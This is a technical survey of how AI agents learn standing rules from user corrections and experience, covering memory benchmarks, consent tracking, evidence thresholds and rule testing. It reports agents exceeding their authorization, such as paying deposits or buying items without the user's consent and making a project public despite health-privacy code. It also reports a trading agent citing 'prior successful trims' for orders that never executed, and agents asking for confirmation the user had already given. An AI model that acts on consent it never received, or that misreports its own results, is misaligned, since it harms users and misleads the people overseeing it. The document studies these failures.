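Picking out the relevant rules didn't help, while checking the agent's work added about 15 points. In the remaining failures, the agent often acknowledged the correction, or repeated it in its plan, but didn't follow it. The percentages depend on one person's preferences and may not hold for others.

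The main experiment used three simulated users with hidden preferences, who corrected the agent during a set of learning tasks. The researchers then froze the agent's memory and gave it new tasks without corrections. ClawArena consists of long scenarios in which the files keep changing, and the MemoryArena tasks involve planning group travel. The figures are the percentage of answers that broke at least one of the user's preferences. PGMem was the strongest competing memory system.

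| Test and model | No memory | PGMem | TellOnce's rules as plain text | Full TellOnce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.8 | 73.6 | 54.6 | 34.7 |
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0 | 81.5 | 58.7 | 39.2 |
| ClawArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.8 | 88.1 | 86.3 | 68.8 |
| MemoryArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 56.5 | 36.5 | 16.8 | 13.6 |
| MemoryArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.2 | 15.6 | 16.9 | 12.6 |
| MemoryArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.8 | 32.7 | 18.2 | 14.5 |

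On travel planning, most of the improvement came from good rules and the checks added little, but the checks mattered much more on ClawArena. The agents completed the tasks about as well as before, scoring within roughly 1.6 points of the best alternative in every case.

However, the experiment leaves out the hardest part of the problem, which is finding the lasting instructions. When a user's feedback mixed lasting preferences with corrections to the current task, the researchers passed only the lasting part to each memory system. The table therefore shows only how well TellOnce applies lasting instructions. The evidence on how well it finds them comes from the test with 192 instructions.

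Checks also enforce mistaken rules. TellOnce reduces this risk by telling the agent that the user's current instructions override stored rules, and by letting the agent appeal a judgment once per answer. But TellOnce also has to decide which rules apply to each task, and this gets harder as rules accumulate. When the library grew from 47 rules to 497, the share of selected rules that applied fell from 84.8% to 70.2%, and the share of applicable rules that it selected fell from 93.3% to 80.0%.

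### When the agent made the suggestion

A correction at least comes from the user. Often the agent proposes the rule itself, and then it has to work out whether the user agreed. (Outside text that poses as the user's wish is a separate danger.)

Suppose a user mentions an invitation from a friend, and the assistant offers to accept it and all future invitations whenever the calendar is free. One user replies, "Perfect, make that the default going forward." Another replies, "How do I get grass stains out of jeans?" Months later, a coworker invites each user to birthday drinks on a free evening. The assistant should accept for the first user and ask the second whether to accept.

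The example comes from *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, by Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026). They call the ability to tell these cases apart Grounding Awareness, after research on how people in a conversation establish what they have agreed on. They also separate preference from authorization. A user who dislikes sales pitches may still want to answer some personally, so the dislike doesn't authorize an assistant to decline them. A user can also authorize an assistant to accept party invitations without particularly liking parties. A memory entry that begins "the user prefers" can leave unclear whether the user authorized the assistant to act.

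Their benchmark has 160 scenarios, each with five versions of the same history. The user accepts the proposal, ignores it, accepts it within limits, or accepts it and later changes it, and in the fifth version the assistant never proposes anything. Each history runs to 18 sessions over two to five months. The main score, Sensitivity, compares the accepted version with the ignored one:

Sensitivity = (pairs in which the agent acts after acceptance and asks after being ignored) / (all pairs)

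An agent that always acts scores 0, and so does one that always asks. An agent that flipped a coin each time would score about 0.25. All four models scored below that with every memory system tested, and the best result was 0.23. Given the complete history, the models scored between 0.03 and 0.14. They did somewhat better at respecting limits the user had set, but the highest score was only 0.43.

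These systems don't have generally poor memories. MemOS, for example, scored 0.75 on a standard test of keeping facts up to date but 0.11 on Sensitivity with the same model.

An agent can lose track of what a user agreed to while saving, retrieving or using that information. LangMem, another memory system, often lost it while saving. In one case, the assistant suggested audiobooks read by their authors, and the user changed the subject to their passport. LangMem recorded that the user "prefers author-narrated audiobooks", and all four models later bought one without asking. A-Mem nearly always stored the user's reply but never retrieved it, because a short "yes" shares few words with a later request. With the full history, the models usually had the evidence but didn't use it. One user had agreed to video "for calls with Leah only", but three of the four models also set up video for a call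 with the user's editor, Priya.

Remembering more of the conversation can make this worse. In another scenario, the assistant had offered to book campsites automatically, and the user had ignored the offer. Three models working from MemOS's notes asked before paying a $95 non-refundable deposit. When the researchers added the text of the old offer to memory, all three booked the site. When they also added that the user had never accepted, two of the three went back to asking.

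Chen and colleagues found the same problem in two complete personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis. When these agents stored a proposal that the user had ignored, they recorded it as confirmed information or a fact about the user 86–100% of the time. OpenJarvis has no field for whether the user accepted something or where it applies, so its design almost guarantees this error. When it stored something the user had agreed to only within limits, it kept those limits just 4–11% of the time.

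### Recording what the user agreed to

Chen and colleagues propose a remedy called the Grounding Layer, which sits on top of an existing memory system and has three parts. A ledger lists each arrangement with who proposed it, whether the user accepted it, its limits and the dialogue that supports it. The agent's own suggestions remain "pending" until the user accepts them. A gate checks each action with outside effects against the ledger before the agent takes it, and blocks those that need the user's confirmation. If an action passes, a further check searches the original conversation for anything the ledger missed.

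The Grounding Layer improved Sensitivity in all ten combinations of model and memory system. With the full history, it rose from 0.06 to 0.56 for DeepSeek-Flash and from 0.13 to 0.49 for Qwen3.8-Flash. The rate of acting without permission fell from 0.51 to 0.13 for DeepSeek-Flash and from 0.53 to 0.12 for Qwen3.8-Flash. Sensitivity also requires agents to act when the user has agreed, so they couldn't have raised it just by asking more often.

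Even in the best result, about half the pairs were wrong. The gate's fixed rules also closely match the scoring rules, so the improvement might be smaller if the scoring reflected a different view of when to ask. If the gate itself fails, the action goes ahead, which is the wrong default for anything irreversible.

It is less certain that the ledger itself helps. In a comparison using MemOS, the researchers removed the ledger but kept the authorization rules and the access to old dialogue. DeepSeek-Flash scored 0.27 without the ledger and 0.44 with it. For Qwen3.8-Flash, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. A separate experiment gives better evidence for recording the user's answer explicitly. When allowed to reason before acting, DeepSeek-Flash scored 0.16 from the raw history and 0.73 from a list of proposals marked as accepted or not.

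### A real preference in the wrong place

Sometimes the user did mean a preference to last, and the agent's only mistake is applying it where it doesn't belong. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, give the example of a user who likes to skim novels. When this user asks the agent to merge a large product catalog, it sets the validation mode to "quick" instead of "comprehensive". The user will probably never see that setting.

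They built 105 scenarios that pair casual memories about, say, impatience or thrift with professional tasks in areas such as healthcare, finance and law. Each task has some critical settings. For each kind of memory, they measured the share of those settings that changed to a worse value than the agent chose with no memory at all. Drift is the difference between the rates for personality memories and for neutral ones:

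drift = r(personality) − r(neutral)

Across eight models, the newest from the first half of 2026, personality memories degraded 38–83% of the critical settings, while neutral memories degraded 5–12%. In this experiment, each memory included its personal context, so the models had enough information to tell that it was irrelevant. Three common memory systems also produced drift, and they often stored the preference as a general directive without that context. Even when the models could reply freely instead of having to make a tool call, they rarely asked for clarification.

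An experiment on one of the models, Llama-3.3-70B, suggests why. The memories shifted the model's internal activity in the same direction as an explicit instruction to behave that way. When the researchers shifted the activity back, the model used the correct setting again in 49 of 66 cases. An anecdote about a user's habits can therefore affect a model much like a rule, even if nobody wrote it as one.

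The percentages don't measure how often this happens to real users, because Dabas and colleagues repeatedly revised the scenarios to produce as much drift as possible in one model, GPT-5.2. Some of the drift also came from memories written to suit a particular task. When the researchers swapped memories between scenarios, drift fell by 15% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 59% for GPT-5.4. But the vulnerable settings exist in real tools. An automated scan flagged 608 of 6,062 public tools. The researchers then tried to induce drift in 50 flagged tools and 50 others, and succeeded with 42 of the flagged tools and 3 of the others. In one case, the agent made a software project public even though it contained code subject to health-privacy law.

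The obvious defenses have drawbacks. A prompt telling GPT-5.4 to ignore irrelevant memories reduced the degradation rate from 50% to 33%, still far above the 7% for neutral memories. A filter that removed irrelevant memories beforehand worked perfectly on the 105 scenarios, where personal and professional life never overlap. On 50 harder cases, it kept only 61% of the relevant memories. For example, when the task is planning a user's meals, a filter has to keep the memory that the user follows the ethics of Peter Singer, a philosopher known for defending animals.

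### Asking the user or inferring

An agent can avoid some of this guesswork by asking, "Should I always do this?" Whether that is worthwhile depends on the cost of the question, and the earlier calculation for promotion extends to this case. Now p is the probability that the user meant a standing rule, B and H are the rule's total benefit and harm, and c is the cost of asking. Assume that the user answers clearly. Then:

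- asking is better than promoting the rule silently if (1 − p)H > c
- asking is better than dropping the rule if pB > c

Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that the user meant the ANSI C request as a general preference. Over 30 later requests, a correct rule would save 20 seconds each time, or ten minutes in all, and a wrong one would waste a minute each time, or 30 minutes in all. The expected loss is therefore two minutes if the agent doesn't store the rule (pB) and 24 minutes if it does ((1 − p)H). Asking takes ten seconds, so the agent should ask. If the user had added "just this once", p would be close to zero and the question would only annoy them. If they had said "from now on", the agent could usually store the rule without asking, unless a misunderstanding would do a lot of harm.

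The calculation assumes that each question burdens the user equally, but twenty questions a day may be much more than twenty times as burdensome as one, because people stop reading them. Approval screens in products have the same problem. Some agents already ask too much: running on DeepSeek-Flash, Hermes asked for confirmation in 68% of cases where the user had already agreed, and OpenJarvis did so in 89%. An overall accuracy score can hide this. OpenJarvis chose the right action 69% of the time across all five kinds of history, but only 7% when the user had accepted the proposal.

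Waiting for explicit agreement isn't always practical either, since people rarely give it. Chen and colleagues examined 395 proposals that a chatbot made in WildChat, a collection of real conversations. Users explicitly accepted 7.3% of the proposals, accepted another 2.0% within limits, and ignored 24.3%. Most commonly, in 41.3% of cases, they carried on with the proposed activity without saying yes.

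A user who responds to a proposal by carrying on with the task has usually consented only to the immediate task. For example, if an assistant offers to register a user for in-person sessions from now on, and the user replies, "Email me the schedule and the address," the user seems happy with this registration but hasn't said anything about the next one. The memory systems Mem0 and LangMem handle such replies differently. Mem0 recorded a general preference in 83% of its stored memories after explicit acceptance, 22% after this kind of reply, and 10% after the user ignored the proposal. For LangMem, the figures were 84%, 79% and 77%, so it recorded a general preference almost as often when the user ignored the proposal as when they accepted it.

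The best argument for inferring preferences is that people reveal a lot about what they want without stating it. In *Towards Natural Personalization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with 100 synthetic users, who expressed their preferences in ways ranging from direct statements to hints spread over several conversations. The models followed preferences less well as the hints became subtler, and even less well when they had to extend a preference to a new area. For example, someone who buys cruelty-free, eco-friendly cosmetics would probably like eco-friendly cleaning products too, but an agent that acted only on explicit rules would never suggest them.

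Guo and colleagues count it as a success when a model carries a preference into a new area, while Dabas and colleagues count it as a failure. I think both are right about their own cases. Concern for animals or the environment is also relevant to choosing cleaning products, but enjoying a quick read is no reason to check a product catalog less carefully. Users can also ignore a suggested cleaning product, but they can't object to a tool setting they don't know about. This favors letting agents infer preferences freely when they make suggestions, but requiring the user's actual agreement before they take consequential actions.

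As a middle course, the agent can act and tell the user what it assumed. In the Grounding Awareness study, human reviewers agreed with 88% of the benchmark's intended answers, and most of their disagreements were about whether this middle course is acceptable. It seems reasonable for Kevin's birthday drinks, since the user can still cancel. It doesn't help with a non-refundable deposit, because the user would learn of the mistake after the deposit was paid.

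## How much evidence a rule needs

An agent that isn't sure what a user meant can ask, but when a candidate rule comes from an outcome, often nobody knows the answer, and the agent has to decide how many episodes are enough. In Du's date-format example, three corrections were enough. In another example from the same survey, a customer-support agent handles hundreds of returns before it concludes that people who received damaged items within seven days can have an express replacement. The difference is reasonable because a wrongly formatted date does less damage than a wrong replacement policy. A short calculation shows how many episodes a rule needs, given the damage a mistake would do.

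### From a threshold to a number of episodes

In the earlier calculation, B was the benefit each time a rule is right, H was the harm each time it is wrong, and promotion paid if the probability p that the rule holds exceeded H/(B + H). To use that threshold, the agent needs an estimate of p. The simplest one is Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession, from the eighteenth century. Assume that the rule has a fixed but unknown success rate x, and that before any evidence every rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely (a uniform prior). After n successes and no failures, the probability that the next use succeeds is

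∫₀¹ x · xⁿ dx / ∫₀¹ xⁿ dx = (n + 1) / (n + 2)

One success gives 2/3, two give 3/4, and nine give 10/11. Requiring this estimate to exceed H/(B + H) and simplifying leaves

(n + 1)B > H

One success is therefore enough only if the harm from a wrong use is less than twice the benefit of a right one. If the harm is nine times the benefit, the estimate must exceed 90%. Eight successes bring it to exactly 90%, so the rule needs nine.

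| Cost of a wrong use | Threshold | Successes needed, with no failures |
|---|---|---|
| One fifth of the gain | 17% | 0 |
| Equal to the gain | 50% | 1 |
| Twice the gain | 67% | 2 |
| 9 times the gain | 90% | 9 |
| 120 times the gain | 99.2% | 120 |

The first row is the cache rule from the deployment example, and the last is the rule about skipping the tests. The formula requires 120 clean releases in a row to justify skipping the tests, but no evidence to justify clearing the cache.

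This is suspicious because the uniform prior starts every rule at 50%, which is already above 17%, even when nobody has a reason to believe the rule. An agent that applied this prior literally would also adopt unsupported rules, such as restarting the laptop before every deployment.

The calculation becomes more sensible once the agent counts the right thing. "Clear the cache before every deployment" is right in a given case only if that deployment would have failed without the clear. The episode with the failed deployment supplies at most one such case, and every earlier deployment that worked without a clear counts against the rule. With s successes and f failures, the condition becomes

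(s + 1)B > (f + 1)H

For the cache rule, B is 10 minutes and H is 2 minutes, so after one success, nine uneventful deployments are enough to reject it. A team that deploys daily will have nine within two weeks. Those deployments don't count against the narrower rule "clear the cache after a deployment fails", because it wouldn't have applied to any of them.

### What the count leaves out

Laplace's formula treats each success as a separate piece of evidence. If the agent clears the cache five times in one afternoon while working on the same broken build, one stale file or one unreliable server may explain all five results. Survey statisticians correct for this kind of overlap by replacing n with an effective number of observations,

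n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between them. If ρ is 0.5, nine successes from one session are worth 1.8, and no number of further successes in that session can bring the total above 2. A rule that needs nine successes can't earn them in an afternoon. (An attacker can also fake repetition by planting the same claim in several places.)

The formula also ignores how many other rules fit the same case. The successful retry supports "wait a minute and try again" exactly as well as it supports "clear the cache". Both get a probability of 2/3, which is impossible if only one of them is the explanation. And the case fits rules of very different breadth:

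- When this project's deployment fails, clear its build cache.
- When any project's deployment fails, clear its build cache.
- When anything fails, clear every cache.

Each rule has one success and no failures. But the third can't be more probable than the first two, because it implies both, and it is almost certainly much less probable. Nine successes in one project would support the first rule but would be little evidence about the second. To justify a broad rule, the agent needs evidence from across the area the rule covers.

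Evidence strongly supports a rule when it is much more likely if the rule is right than if it is wrong. Suppose that stale files and a brief outage seem equally likely at first. If stale files were the cause, the retry after the cache clear was almost certain to work. If an outage was the cause, the retry had perhaps a 90% chance of working anyway. By Bayes' rule, the probability of stale files after the successful retry is 1/(1 + 0.9), or about 53%. That is an increase of about three percentage points, compared with seventeen under Laplace's formula.

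### When one case is enough

One explicit instruction is enough to justify a standing rule, as the previous section explained, and so is one reading of a written policy. Du's support agent could have read the company's rules on damaged items once instead of inferring them from hundreds of returns.

One case can also be enough if the agent can recreate the suspected cause. Suppose the agent puts the old files back into the cache, and the next deployment fails too. This second failure is almost certain if stale files caused the first, but has perhaps a 5% chance if the cause was an outage that has since ended. The probability that stale files were the cause therefore rises from 53% to 96%. Software is well suited to this test because much of it is deterministic. A fix either works under given conditions or it doesn't, so the uniform prior, which treats a 40% success rate as no less likely than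 100%, is the wrong starting point.

The third case is when the agent can explain why something worked. Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli (1986), in *Explanation-Based Generalization*, gave the classical account of this. Most learning programs of the time compared many examples and kept the features they shared, but couldn't justify the result. Mitchell and his coauthors' method needs only one example, along with enough knowledge to prove why it is an example. It has four inputs:

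- **The goal concept** is what the program should learn to recognize. In their illustration, it is when one object can safely go on top of another. This is safe if the lower object isn't fragile or if the upper one is lighter.
- **The training example** is a red box on a blue end table. The box has a volume of 1 and a density of 0.1.
- **The domain theory** is the background knowledge. An object's weight is its volume times its density, and an end table weighs 5 by default.
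- **The operationality criterion** requires the learned rule to use only terms that the program can easily check, such as volume.

The program first explains why the stack is safe: the box weighs 0.1 and the table weighs 5, so the box is lighter. This proof uses the volume, the density and the fact that the lower object is an end table. It doesn't use the colors, so the program discards them.

Next, the program works backward through the proof to find what each step required. To prove that one object could safely go on another, it needed only to show that the first was lighter. It could calculate the first object's weight by multiplying volume by density, and it used the default weight for the end table. The resulting general rule is that if y is an end table and x's volume times its density is less than 5, x can safely go on y. The rule applies to boxes of any color and size, and to things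 that aren't boxes.

Explaining why the cache fix worked would also set the scope of its rule, which a count of successes can't do. Suppose the build tool reuses any cached file with a matching name, without comparing dates, and a source file changed after the tool cached its output. The deployment then combined old and new code, and clearing the cache forced a full rebuild. This explanation depends on the dates and how the tool works, not on the branch, the day or the project. So the rule should be "if this tool's cached files are older than their sources, clear the cache."

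But the rule depends on the theory being correct. If an end table weighed only 3, the stacking rule would still approve a box that weighs 4. Repeating the proof would never expose the mistake, because the mistake is in the default weight. The method also misses safe cases. A sturdy table can hold something heavier than itself, but the rule requires the box to be lighter because the proof relied on that condition. In the journal's next issue, DeJong and Mooney's *Explanation-Based Learning* listed six problems with the framework, including its treatment of operationality and of learning from observation, and proposed another way to generalize from explanations.

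A language model has a much broader domain theory than any program from 1986, but its explanations aren't proofs. The BenchTrace experiments showed that a model can correctly identify which steps went wrong and still be mistaken about why. An agent's explanation is useful for deciding which conditions belong in the rule, but it shouldn't replace further evidence unless the agent can check the explanation's steps, for example by looking at the dates on the cached files.

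### How existing systems count

Several systems keep a tally for each rule. In an early example, *ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2023), an agent practiced on training tasks, and GPT-4 then drew rules from the logs. GPT-4 received the current list of rules and either a failed and a successful attempt at the same task or a batch of successes on different tasks. It could add, edit, upvote or downvote a rule. A new rule started with a count of two. An upvote or an edit added one, a downvote subtracted one, and the software deleted any rule whose count reached zero. On later tasks, the agent received the whole list.

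ExpeL therefore uses its count to remove rules, not to admit them. A rule drawn from one comparison goes on the list immediately and stays there unless the model downvotes it twice. The votes are also weak evidence. The prompt asks for an upvote if a rule is "strongly relevant for the task" and a downvote if it contradicts or duplicates another, so a true rule can lose support because it resembles another rule. The votes don't depend on whether attempts that used the rule went better. And because an edit adds one to the count, a reworded rule ends up with more support than the original wording had.

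*AECG* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) handles rewording more carefully. It describes a memory system for teams of agents that turns stored procedures into more general skills. Because a model rewrites the procedure, the skill inherits only half of the procedure's evidence. A procedure with nine successes and one failure has an estimated success rate of 10/12, or 83%. The skill starts with 4.5 successes and half a failure, which gives 5.5/7, or 79%. The estimate hardly drops, but it rests on half as many observations, so each new result changes it more.

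AECG also treats success and failure differently. When a task succeeds, the skills in use share the credit. When a task fails, two model judges separately read the log, and either can decline to answer. The failure lowers a skill's score only if both judges name that skill at the same level of the team, with an average confidence of at least 0.70.

This protects good skills from blame for unrelated failures, but a success doesn't show which skill was responsible either. Suppose a skill has no effect, and the team completes 60% of the tasks on which it uses that skill alone. If the judges blame the skill for one in five of the failures, its score will be nearly 90%.

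AECG scores each procedure by taking its estimated success rate and subtracting the standard deviation, which penalizes procedures with little evidence. If all outcomes were successes, one success gives a score of about 0.43 and nine give about 0.83. The system promotes a procedure if its score beats the average at its level of the team by more than 0.05. The evidence a procedure needs therefore depends on how the other procedures score, and one success could be enough where most have none. It doesn't depend on how harmful a mistake would be.

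AECG had the best score in 11 of 12 combinations of agent framework and benchmark. It normally lets the team use a skill only at the level its evidence came from, such as overall planning or one agent's role. In the most informative test, Tian and colleagues removed this restriction on ScienceWorld, a set of text-based science tasks. Success fell from 68.2% to 51.3%, below the 55.7% that the team achieved with no memory, and 36.5% of skill uses were outside the level that the evidence supported. The main ablations didn't vary the treatment of failures or the halving of evidence, so it is unclear how much either contributes.

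Old successes can also hide recent failures. AECG keeps a second estimate that gives less weight to older results, and it reviews a skill when this estimate falls below the long-run one. When Tian and colleagues deliberately corrupted some skills, the system reviewed them after an average of 3.8 uses, compared with 9.7 when it had only the long-run estimate.

Another approach is to wait until similar episodes recur. Xu and Wang (2026), in *Lifelong Context Adaptation through Bidirectional Memory-Skill Learning*, describe a system called MemCryst that periodically groups its stored episodes by similarity. For each group of at least three episodes, a model writes a skill from up to five of them, replacing specific names and values with blanks. A separate call to the model then audits the skill against 13 checks, of which it must pass at least ten. A skill could therefore pass the audit even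 if its stated scope includes tasks that its episodes don't support and it doesn't apply to most of those episodes.

Recurrence shows that a skill would have plenty of chances to be used. It is weaker evidence that the skill is right, because the same type of task can recur with a different cause each time. Three failed deployments would probably form a group even if the causes were a stale cache, an outage and an expired password. A group can also consist entirely of failures.

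More episodes seem to help MemCryst refine its skills. A skill for examining objects under a lamp in ALFWorld originally applied if the agent could see a lamp or had picked up the object. A later version required both. Over 600 tasks, the system accepted 154 revisions and ended up with only five skills. But the measured benefit of revision was small. Agents solved 63.2% of tasks with revision and 62.0% when the text of each skill stayed fixed. Agents that received skills without any stored facts solved 50.5%, less than the 56.2% solved by agents with no memory.

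MemCryst also uses Laplace's formula, to rank stored facts. If the agent saw a fact on n tasks and succeeded on h of them, the fact's score is (h + 1)/(n + 2). Xu and Wang warn that this isn't the probability that the fact is true, since everything the agent saw on a successful task gets the same credit. Their agent succeeded on 63% of tasks, so a useless fact it saw often enough would also score about 63%. If an agent used such a score to promote rules, a useless rule would pass whenever the harm from a mistake was less than about 1.7 times the gain. A fairer test would compare the agent's success rate with and without the rule.

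### One episode against two

*Beyond Endpoint Performance* (September 2026) provides the most direct comparison of the two thresholds, using a benchmark it introduced called EvoPathBench. The agent trades in a simulated market based on price records from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Each episode has 24 steps, and the agent can place orders at three of them. Its score is its return minus penalties for breaking trading limits or letting losses grow too large. After each episode, the agent can update its memory, but the underlying model stays the same.

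The benchmark has 1,800 streams of five episodes, split equally among three designs.

| Stream | The five learning episodes | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Accumulation | All from one type of market | Whether lessons help in new episodes |
| Interference | Two from one type, then three from other types | Whether early lessons survive later ones |
| Reversal | Three with one pattern, then two with the opposite pattern | Whether the agent revises an outdated rule |

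There are six types of market, including one where prices keep drifting in the same direction and one where they return to an underlying value. Before the first update and after each later one, the researchers freeze a copy of the agent's memory and test it on held-out episodes, which the agent never learns from. Some of these resemble the learning episodes but have new prices. Others, called transfer episodes, also change how the market data looks or how the agent's opponents behave. The gain is the agent's score minus the score of an agent that goes through the same stream without learning.

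The researchers ran ten configurations on two models, Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi-K3. Two of the configurations use the same rule format and retrieval method but require different amounts of evidence. One lets a single episode create or change a rule. The other keeps a rule pending until two episodes have led the agent to propose the same strategy under the same conditions.

| Measure | Rules from one episode | Rules needing two |
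|---|---|---|
| Gain on similar episodes | −0.460 | −0.036 |
| Gain on transfer episodes | −0.166 | +0.062 |
| Effect of having the stored rules during the test | −0.208 | +0.127 |
| Improvement after two reversed episodes | +0.716 | −0.180 |

Rules from one episode made the agent worse than if it had learned nothing. Requiring a second episode removed nearly all of that loss, leaving the agent about as good as it would have been with no memory. The third row compares the same agent with its rules switched on and off, so it is the best evidence that the rules were responsible. A third configuration kept each lesson as a note on its own episode and used it only when conditions matched exactly. It gained 0.169 on similar episodes and 0.162 on transfer episodes, but switching its notes off made almost no difference.

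The best configuration, SkillBoost, gained 1.597 and 0.537. It writes several candidate skill documents and tests them before saving one. It used more than three times as many tokens as the two-episode design. In this benchmark, testing a rule worked much better than waiting for it to come up again.

These are averages without error bars, and the results are noisy. When the researchers ran one saved SkillBoost document 50 times on the same held-out episode, the gain averaged 0.817 with a standard deviation of 0.912. The order of the learning episodes also matters. With the same five episodes in three different orders, SkillBoost's overall gain was −0.205, 5.887 or 0.616, and a different method ranked first each time. The two-episode design varied less, from 0.479 to 2.355. Learning from one episode is also particularly unreliable in trading, where luck affects the results so much, while a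 coding agent that can reproduce a failed build is in a better position.

The second episode may have helped so little partly because the design requires only that two episodes suggest the same strategy. Neither episode has to have gone well, so an agent that misreads its results the same way twice will meet the requirement.

A published log from another configuration, which gives the agent its raw history, shows such a misreading. The agent, running on Kimi-K3, held 20 units of an asset and repeatedly tried to sell five when the price looked high. It always asked for slightly too much, so none of its orders went through in any of the five episodes. It made a small profit each time because it still held the asset, whose price had risen. Yet from the third episode on, it justified further sell orders by citing "prior successful trims". A system that counted the agent's own conclusions would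 have found more and more support for selling.

On the reversal streams, rules from one episode improved more than any other configuration, by 0.716, but they also started from the lowest point. Their gain rose from −0.628 before the agent saw the reversed pattern to 0.088 after two reversed episodes, so much of the improvement may have come from getting rid of bad rules. No configuration's revision effect was statistically significant after a Holm correction, which guards against chance findings across many comparisons.

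A higher threshold would probably still slow revision. If a replacement rule needs two episodes, one counterexample isn't enough, and these streams contained only two counterexamples. An agent can reduce this problem by requiring more evidence to adopt a rule than to suspend one. The two-episode design partly does this, since the model can explicitly cancel a rule after one episode.

### The cost of stricter acceptance

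A separate EvoPathBench experiment measured both false and missed promotions. After each episode, an agent proposed new versions of a skill document. With open acceptance, it could save a version without any checks. With safeguards, it could save one only if trial runs showed an improvement over the current document without worse performance in too many cases. The researchers then tested every version, including the rejected ones, on held-out episodes.

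| Measure | Open acceptance | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful updates saved | 12.4% | 6.2% |
| Improvements missed | 0.0% | 16.5% |
| Saved updates that improved held-out performance | 9.3% | 29.5% |
| Share of the possible gain obtained | 69.0% | 47.2% |
| Agreement between trial runs and held-out results | 56.9% | 55.8% |

The safeguards halved the harmful updates, mainly because the agent made fewer changes. The last row shows that they didn't make the trial runs any better at predicting which updates would help. The zero for open acceptance also makes that approach look better than it was. An agent with no safeguards rarely turns everything down, which probably explains the zero, and that agent still selected only 52.9% of the beneficial versions.

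If both error rates are shares of the same set of decisions, the safeguards prevented 6.2 harmful updates and 16.5 helpful ones per hundred decisions. On those two errors alone, the safeguards are worthwhile if the average harmful update does more than about 2.7 times as much harm as the average helpful one does good. They seem to have been worthwhile here, since they raised the gain by 0.368 on similar episodes and by 1.420 on transfer episodes. For low-stakes rules, such as when to clear a cache, the same safeguards could easily do more harm than good.

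In the third row, fewer than one in ten updates saved without safeguards improved performance on new episodes. An agent whose lessons are this unreliable should start well below Laplace's starting point of 50% and require correspondingly more evidence.

An agent needs still more evidence when it considers more candidates. When the researchers had the agent propose four versions instead of one, the best version available got better, but the gain on transfer episodes fell by 1.463. With more versions, one is more likely to look good in the trial runs by luck. A model runs the same risk when it picks the most promising lesson from a long log, even though it writes down only one candidate.

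Additional evidence can even count against the right rule if circumstances have changed. In one reversal stream, SkillBoost tested several documents on both old and new tasks. It requires that fewer than a quarter of the test cases get worse, so it rejected a document that gained 12.1 points on the new task but did worse on an earlier one. It also rejected the document with the highest average, because that one lost 8.9 points on the new task, and it ended up saving nothing. The first document may have been what the agent needed, since the pattern behind the earlier tasks no longer held. To recognize this, an agent needs a record of when each piece of evidence was collected and under what conditions, which a simple tally of successes and failures doesn't include.

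## Testing a candidate rule before adopting it

A team that deploys once a day could wait weeks for enough failures to judge its cache rule. An agent can often get better evidence in an afternoon by causing the failures itself. It can recreate the stale cache, then break a deployment in another way, such as with an expired password, to see whether the rule makes that failure harder to fix.

### Checking that the task was done

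*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes an early, simple test. A Minecraft agent prompted GPT-4 to write a program for a task such as crafting a stone shovel, ran the program in the game, and sent any errors back for another try. After each try, a second instance of GPT-4 used the agent's inventory and surroundings to assess whether the task was complete. If it was, the software saved the program as a skill. After four unsuccessful rounds, the agent moved on to another task.

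Without this check, the agent discovered 73% fewer kinds of item. Bad skills may not explain the whole drop, because the agent also used the check to decide when to stop retrying a task. The judge also made mistakes, such as sometimes failing to count spider string in the inventory as evidence that the agent had beaten a spider.

Passing the check means that a program worked once, in the situation that prompted it. It doesn't show whether the program works elsewhere or interferes with other tasks. The cache rule would pass because the site was up after the agent cleared the cache.

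Voyager's skills transferred well. In a new Minecraft world, with an empty inventory, the agent succeeded in all 12 attempts at four unfamiliar tasks, and it needed fewer rounds of prompting than a version without the skill library. AutoGPT, a different agent, failed all 12 attempts on its own but succeeded in 4 with Voyager's library. But skills transfer more easily between Minecraft worlds than they do in deployment, since a stone shovel takes the same materials in every world.

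### Stating a rule so that it can fail

*When Should Agents Remember?* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) begins with a pilot study of lessons stored in memory untested. After each episode, an agent wrote a free-form summary of what it had learned, and the researchers then compared its performance with and without that lesson. Many lessons helped on new tasks of the same kind but hurt on tasks that only looked similar. Broad lessons with no stated conditions hurt performance more than specific ones, including on tasks the agent had already solved.

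The damage grew as the agent stored more lessons, especially when it kept every lesson that had helped on its original episode, which is close to Voyager's test. Adding a narrower condition to some of the harmful lessons reduced the harm and kept much of the benefit.

The paper's system, Falsification-Gated Self-Evolution (FGSE), therefore requires each candidate rule to have four parts. The flight-booking rule below comes from the paper, and the last column shows the same four parts for the cache rule.

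| Part | Flight-booking rule | Cache rule |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition | The user asks for a round trip and gives both cities and both dates | A deployment has failed, and the cached files are older than their sources |
| Behavior change | Select round-trip mode, fill in both dates, and confirm both flights before booking | Clear the cache and deploy again |
| Expected effect | The booking record contains valid outbound and return flights | The live site contains only current code |
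| Verifier | A program that inspects the booking database | A program that compares the live site with the source files |

FGSE adds the rule to the agent temporarily and tries it on 40 probes, which are tasks chosen to test that rule:

- **Eight target probes** fit the precondition but differ from the original episode in their details. For the cache rule, these could be stale caches in other projects.
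- **Sixteen falsification probes** try to make the rule fail. They include borderline cases, cases that narrowly violate the precondition, and decoys that look right but need a different action, such as an error that mentions the cache but comes from an expired password.
- **Sixteen regression probes** are tasks the agent can already do, such as deployments that work without a cache clear.

FGSE ranks the possible falsification probes by how likely they are to expose a problem. It uses only probes that the verifier can score consistently. For each probe x, it compares the verifier's score J, from 0 to 1, with and without the rule:

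Δ(x) = J(with the rule, x) − J(without the rule, x)

It then calculates three statistics:

- The gain G is the average of Δ over the target probes.
- The failure rate F is the share of falsification probes on which Δ is negative or the expected effect is missing.
- The damage D is the average drop over the regression probes, counting any improvement as zero.

The rule goes into force only if G ≥ 3%, F ≤ 5% and D ≤ 1%. Because improvements count as zero in D, a rule can't make up for breaking one old task by doing better on another. (Read literally, the definition of F would penalize the flight rule for leaving a one-way booking alone, since no return flight appears. Presumably the effect has to appear only where the rule should act.)

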